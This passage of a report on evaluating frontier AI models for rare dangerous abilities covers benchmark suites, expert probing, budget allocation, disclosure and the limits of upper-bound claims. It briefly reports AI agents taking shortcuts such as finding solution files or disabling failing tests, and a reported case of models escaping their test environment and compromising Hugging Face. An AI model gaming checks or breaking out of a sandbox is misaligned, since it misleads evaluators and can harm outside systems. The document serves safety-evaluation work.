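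American guidance is voluntary and less demanding. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money. NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, describes how an organisation can assemble its own assessment from several kinds of test. NIST had already tried a fixed combination in its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), which used the same tasks in model testing, red-teaming and field tests with ordinary users.

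Government evaluators from nine countries and the EU describe a similar division of labour in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They recommend automated tests as a baseline or screening tool within a "layered" approach. But the document covers only the automated layer, not expert assessment, red-teaming or uplift studies, and it doesn't explain how to interpret results, so evaluators have to work out for themselves how the layers fit together.

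METR writes example safety policies for developers to adapt. One has separate parts for exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming and the use of the findings, and METR (2025) kept open-ended testing in a later version. Developers' own policies are much weaker here. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of 12 companies committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk or to using red-team findings to revise their account of how harm might occur. The paper assessed written commitments, which may not match practice. Anthropic's policy was among the 12, but its specialists still carried out the open-ended search that led the company to withhold Claude Mythos Preview.

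### Run a broad suite and read the results

No official text sets out a full procedure for finding rare abilities, but the evidence supports a fairly definite one. Evaluators start with a broad suite of automated tests, because these are cheap to run and their gaps show where experts should probe. They first write down what they expect each benchmark to measure and check whether it is saturated. They then do a small trial run to catch software faults. If the scores fall well below the developer's own, the company hosting the model may be serving a degraded version.

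Evaluators who adjust their prompts on the same tasks they report will overstate the model's ability. The International Network suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, then using 70–80% of the suite for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score. This split works badly for rare abilities. Suppose a model has an ability that it uses reliably, but only one task in 2,000 calls for it. A suite of 1,000 tasks has a 39% chance of containing such a task, while a reporting set of 250 has a 12% chance. Evaluators should pass surprising successes from the tuning tasks to the experts, even though those successes can't count toward the score.

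The next step is to read the transcripts. The Network recommends reading failed and anomalous runs, but for rare abilities, unexpected successes matter just as much, such as passing a task once in many attempts or passing one that generally stronger models failed. The reader first has to rule out shortcuts, such as finding a solution file or disabling a failing test. Near-misses are also informative. An agent that completes nine of ten steps before running out of tokens gets the same mark as one that fails at the first step, but a larger budget would probably help only the agent that ran out of tokens.

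The transcript of one long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so software has to do much of the reading. Kapoor and colleagues warn that any such analysis may miss something noteworthy. People should check a random sample of the transcripts the software did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones can't show what it missed.

### Send experts where the suite is weakest

Experts are most useful where the suite is saturated, has few tasks or has produced a surprising result. If the model passes every task, the expert looks for harder ones. If the suite has few tasks in a field, the expert tries kinds of task that it lacks. After a surprising success, the expert varies the task until the model fails, which helps to show what the ability depends on. Experts should also spend some sessions on subjects outside the suite, since the model may have abilities that don't show up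 in the suite's results.

Before a session begins, the expert writes down what a success would show. During the session, people can remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, provided they record when, how and why they stepped in. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend a dry run and a second agent that watches for unintended actions. Such precautions matter because tests can cause harm. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions a case in which OpenAI models reportedly escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

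The log should cover every attempt, including the dull ones. Each entry should record the model version, prompt, harness, budget, cost, human help, result and reason for stopping. This takes discipline, because an expert following a promising lead will not want to stop to record ideas that failed. After testing a few models, an evaluator with complete logs could roughly estimate how often its experts look in the right place.

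### Turn findings into scored tests

Once a second team has confirmed a finding, evaluators can build a scored test around it, roughly as ExploitBench and ExploitGym did for building exploits. The test needs fresh variants of the original task, which is a poor measure of the success rate because the expert noticed it because the model succeeded. It also needs enough attempts to detect a rare ability. By the rule of three, an ability that works 5% of the time needs about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

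The test also needs stages that no current model can reach. Scoring each stage separately lets evaluators see progress before a model can finish the whole task. Automatic grading makes the test easy to repeat, but the International Network warns that it can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score. Experts should check a sample of the grades, including some from the hardest stages.

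Evaluators then run the test on older and newer models. The scoring must stay the same for every model, but the prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. If an older model passes with the new harness, the ability is not new and the earlier tests missed it. Comparing setups can also give advance warning. The AI Security Institute thinks that what a model can do today with elaborate elicitation may indicate what future models will be able to do, but it presents this idea as promising, not established.

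Testing continues after release, because users will try far more things than any team of experts. The Code's suggestions include collecting user feedback, paying rewards for reported problems, and monitoring public forums and software repositories. Experts can use each credible report to decide what to probe next. The Code also requires companies to reconsider their assessment when a model gains new tools or a larger computing budget, since either can reveal an ability that the original tests could not.

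### Dividing a budget

Suppose an evaluator has $100,000 and a suite of 1,000 tasks. Each attempt at a task costs $10, which is about the average in AISI's hacking tests with large token budgets. Writing and checking a new task costs $290, and a day of an expert's time costs $3,000. Running the whole suite once costs $10,000, which leaves $90,000.

The model has three abilities that nobody knows about:

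- An unreliable ability is relevant to 1% of tasks, including ten in the suite, and the model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at them.
- A thinly covered ability works every time but is relevant to only one task in 2,000.
- An ability outside the suite is relevant to no task that the suite's designers would think of writing. There is a 50% chance that none of the available experts would think of it either. Otherwise, each expert day has a 2% chance of finding it.

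The table shows the chance of detecting each ability, assuming perfect grading and experts who work only outside the suite's subjects.

| Use of the remaining $90,000 | Unreliable ability | Thinly covered ability | Ability outside the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 39% | 0% |
| Nine more attempts at every task | 63% | 39% | 0% |
| 300 new tasks, one attempt each | 12% | 48% | 0% |
| 30 expert days | 10% | 39% | 23% |
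| One-third on each | 34% | 42% | 9% |

If the three abilities matter equally, the evaluator should spend the whole budget on more attempts. But an ability that nobody has thought to test may matter more, because nobody will have prepared for it. If it matters twice as much as each of the others, the best plan is about five more attempts at every task and 13 expert days. If it matters more than about 2.4 times as much, 30 expert days are better than nine more attempts at every task.

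An even split is not the best choice in any of these cases, mainly because new tasks are poor value at this price. They can be much worse value if they take longer to complete. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks for comparison would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, or $20,000 per task. At that rate, the remaining $90,000 would pay for four tasks.

More attempts help only if the model's results vary from one attempt to the next. If they don't, new tasks would be more useful than repeated attempts. A pilot with several attempts at each of a sample of tasks would show whether the results vary. The statistical methods in NIST's report AI 800-3, which the agency tried on 22 models and three benchmarks, can help separate sources of variation and estimate each task's difficulty.

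The price of an attempt also matters. An ExploitBench attempt with Mythos Preview cost $204. At that price, one pass through 1,000 tasks would cost twice the budget, so an evaluator would need experts to choose a few dozen tasks.

Variety among the experts can matter as much as their skill. Doubling their daily chance of success from 2% to 4% would raise the chance of finding the outside ability from 23% to 35%. Recruiting people from other fields would raise it from 23% to 34% if doing so cut the chance of a shared blind spot from 50% to 25%.

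All these figures are invented except the costs taken from real tests, and a real evaluator would not know most of them at the start. The evaluator therefore has good reason to run the suite once before committing the rest of the money. The first run costs a tenth of the budget, and its transcripts may reveal better places for the experts to probe.

### What to disclose and what to claim

The Code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, compare results across model versions and with human performance where possible, and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Random samples help to reveal a badly designed test but are unlikely to reveal a rare ability. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, five samples have a 0.5% chance of including a success. The Code partly deals with this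 by also requiring any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

A report that combines fixed tests with expert probing also needs to disclose how many attempts the experts made (including failures), which subjects they covered, what their own fields were and what help they gave. It should also say how often the same procedure finds an ability in a model known to have it. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success relative to effort where possible, for example as a success rate per dollar. They also want evaluators to publish their logs, so that outsiders can check the analysis even when they can't repeat the run.

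Each kind of result supports a different claim.

| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a fixed suite | How the model compares with others on these tasks and in this setup | The model has no unusual abilities |
| No successes in *n* independent attempts | The success rate on such tasks is probably below 3/*n* in this setup | A better-equipped tester would also fail |
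| Expert success that a second team reproduced | The model can do the task with the help described | The model does it reliably or better than its rivals |
| Failed expert search | The ability is somewhat less likely, depending on how often the search finds known abilities | The ability is absent |
| Score on a test built from a finding | How often the model succeeds, and whether newer models do better | Anything about unrelated abilities |
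| Uplift trial | How much these models helped people like the participants | What experts or autonomous agents could do |

Companies are most likely to overstate their findings when they report that experts found nothing. If four virologists spent ten days on a model and found no dangerous ability, reporting those details lets readers assess the result. Claiming only that the model has no dangerous ability in virology omits those details and goes beyond what ten days of searching can establish.

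### Cost, experts, secrecy and speed

Even several expert campaigns at $100,000 each would be cheap for the handful of large developers that the Code's drafters had in mind. Cost is a serious objection for independent evaluators, though, and the International Network says it is still an open question what they should prioritise when money is short. They would probably do best to run existing suites and spend what is left on a few experts in one field, without claiming to have covered the others.

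More money would not immediately produce more experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code requires companies to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption is sensible given the shortage, but it will apply most often in small, specialised fields, where a company's own staff are also least likely to notice an unusual ability. Automated search can take over some of the repetitive work, leaving experts free to choose where to search and judge surprising results.

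Keeping tasks private protects a benchmark from contamination, and some findings, such as a working exploit, are too dangerous to publish, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Under the Code, companies give the AI Office an unredacted report and publish a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They also may not delay the publication of independent evaluators' findings after release by more than 30 business days, except where disclosure would materially increase the risk or in similarly exceptional cases. Evaluators can usually publish the number of attempts, the costs and the scoring rules without revealing the dangerous content, so secrecy seldom justifies leaving those out.

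Probing also takes time, and companies have little of it just before a release. Longer evaluations let testers design new methods and fix mistakes, but they can delay the release. Companies can reduce the delay by probing early versions during training. The Code already requires lighter tests at chosen points in development, followed by a full assessment before release. The final version may differ from the one the experts probed, as the checkpoints of Mythos Preview did, so before release evaluators should rerun every test built from a finding. These reruns are quick, which is one of the main benefits of turning findings into scored tests.

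### Whether tests can still set an upper limit

A more basic objection is that no practical set of tests can now establish what a leading model cannot do. Many safety policies depend on establishing this, because companies justify a release partly by showing that the model's capabilities fall below a dangerous level. A fixed benchmark can support that argument only while models still fail it.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of a set of evaluations that Anthropic had used to rule out a high level of danger in earlier models, so they could no longer rule it out. To decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic instead surveyed 16 of its own researchers, who said that it could not. METR's tests also gave only a loose limit, putting the model's time horizon at about 12 hours with a confidence interval that extended to 60 hours.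 Some evaluators expect that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in leading models.

The argument is convincing for old benchmarks, but new ones can still be useful. A model that fails most of a hard test under generous conditions has shown a limit in that field, at least for that setup. ExploitGym still showed such a limit when Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks out of a likely maximum of around 580. These limits don't last long, and each replacement test tends to cost more than the last. Using unsolved math problems avoids some of the expense, since nobody has to write an answer key. But once somebody publishes a solution, later models may have seen it in training, so evaluators have to test all the current models on a problem at about the same time.

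Benchmarks used to put an upper bound on estimates of a model's general ability, which gave some indirect reassurance about everything else it might be able to do. Saturated benchmarks no longer provide that bound, and benchmarks never put a firm one on rare abilities.

Expert probing can't replace that limit, because a failed search is weak evidence unless the experts have shown that they usually find the capabilities a model has. Surveys and forecasts can also be unreliable, because the people who know a model best often work for the company that wants to release it, and outside forecasters may lack crucial information. Uplift trials are more direct, but they can take months, by which time the model may be out of date.

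The Code requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. A margin is reasonable when evaluators can estimate how far off their tests might be, for example from how much scores rose when they last increased the budget. When they can't, a company deciding on a release should assume the model has the ability and ask whether its safeguards would be enough.
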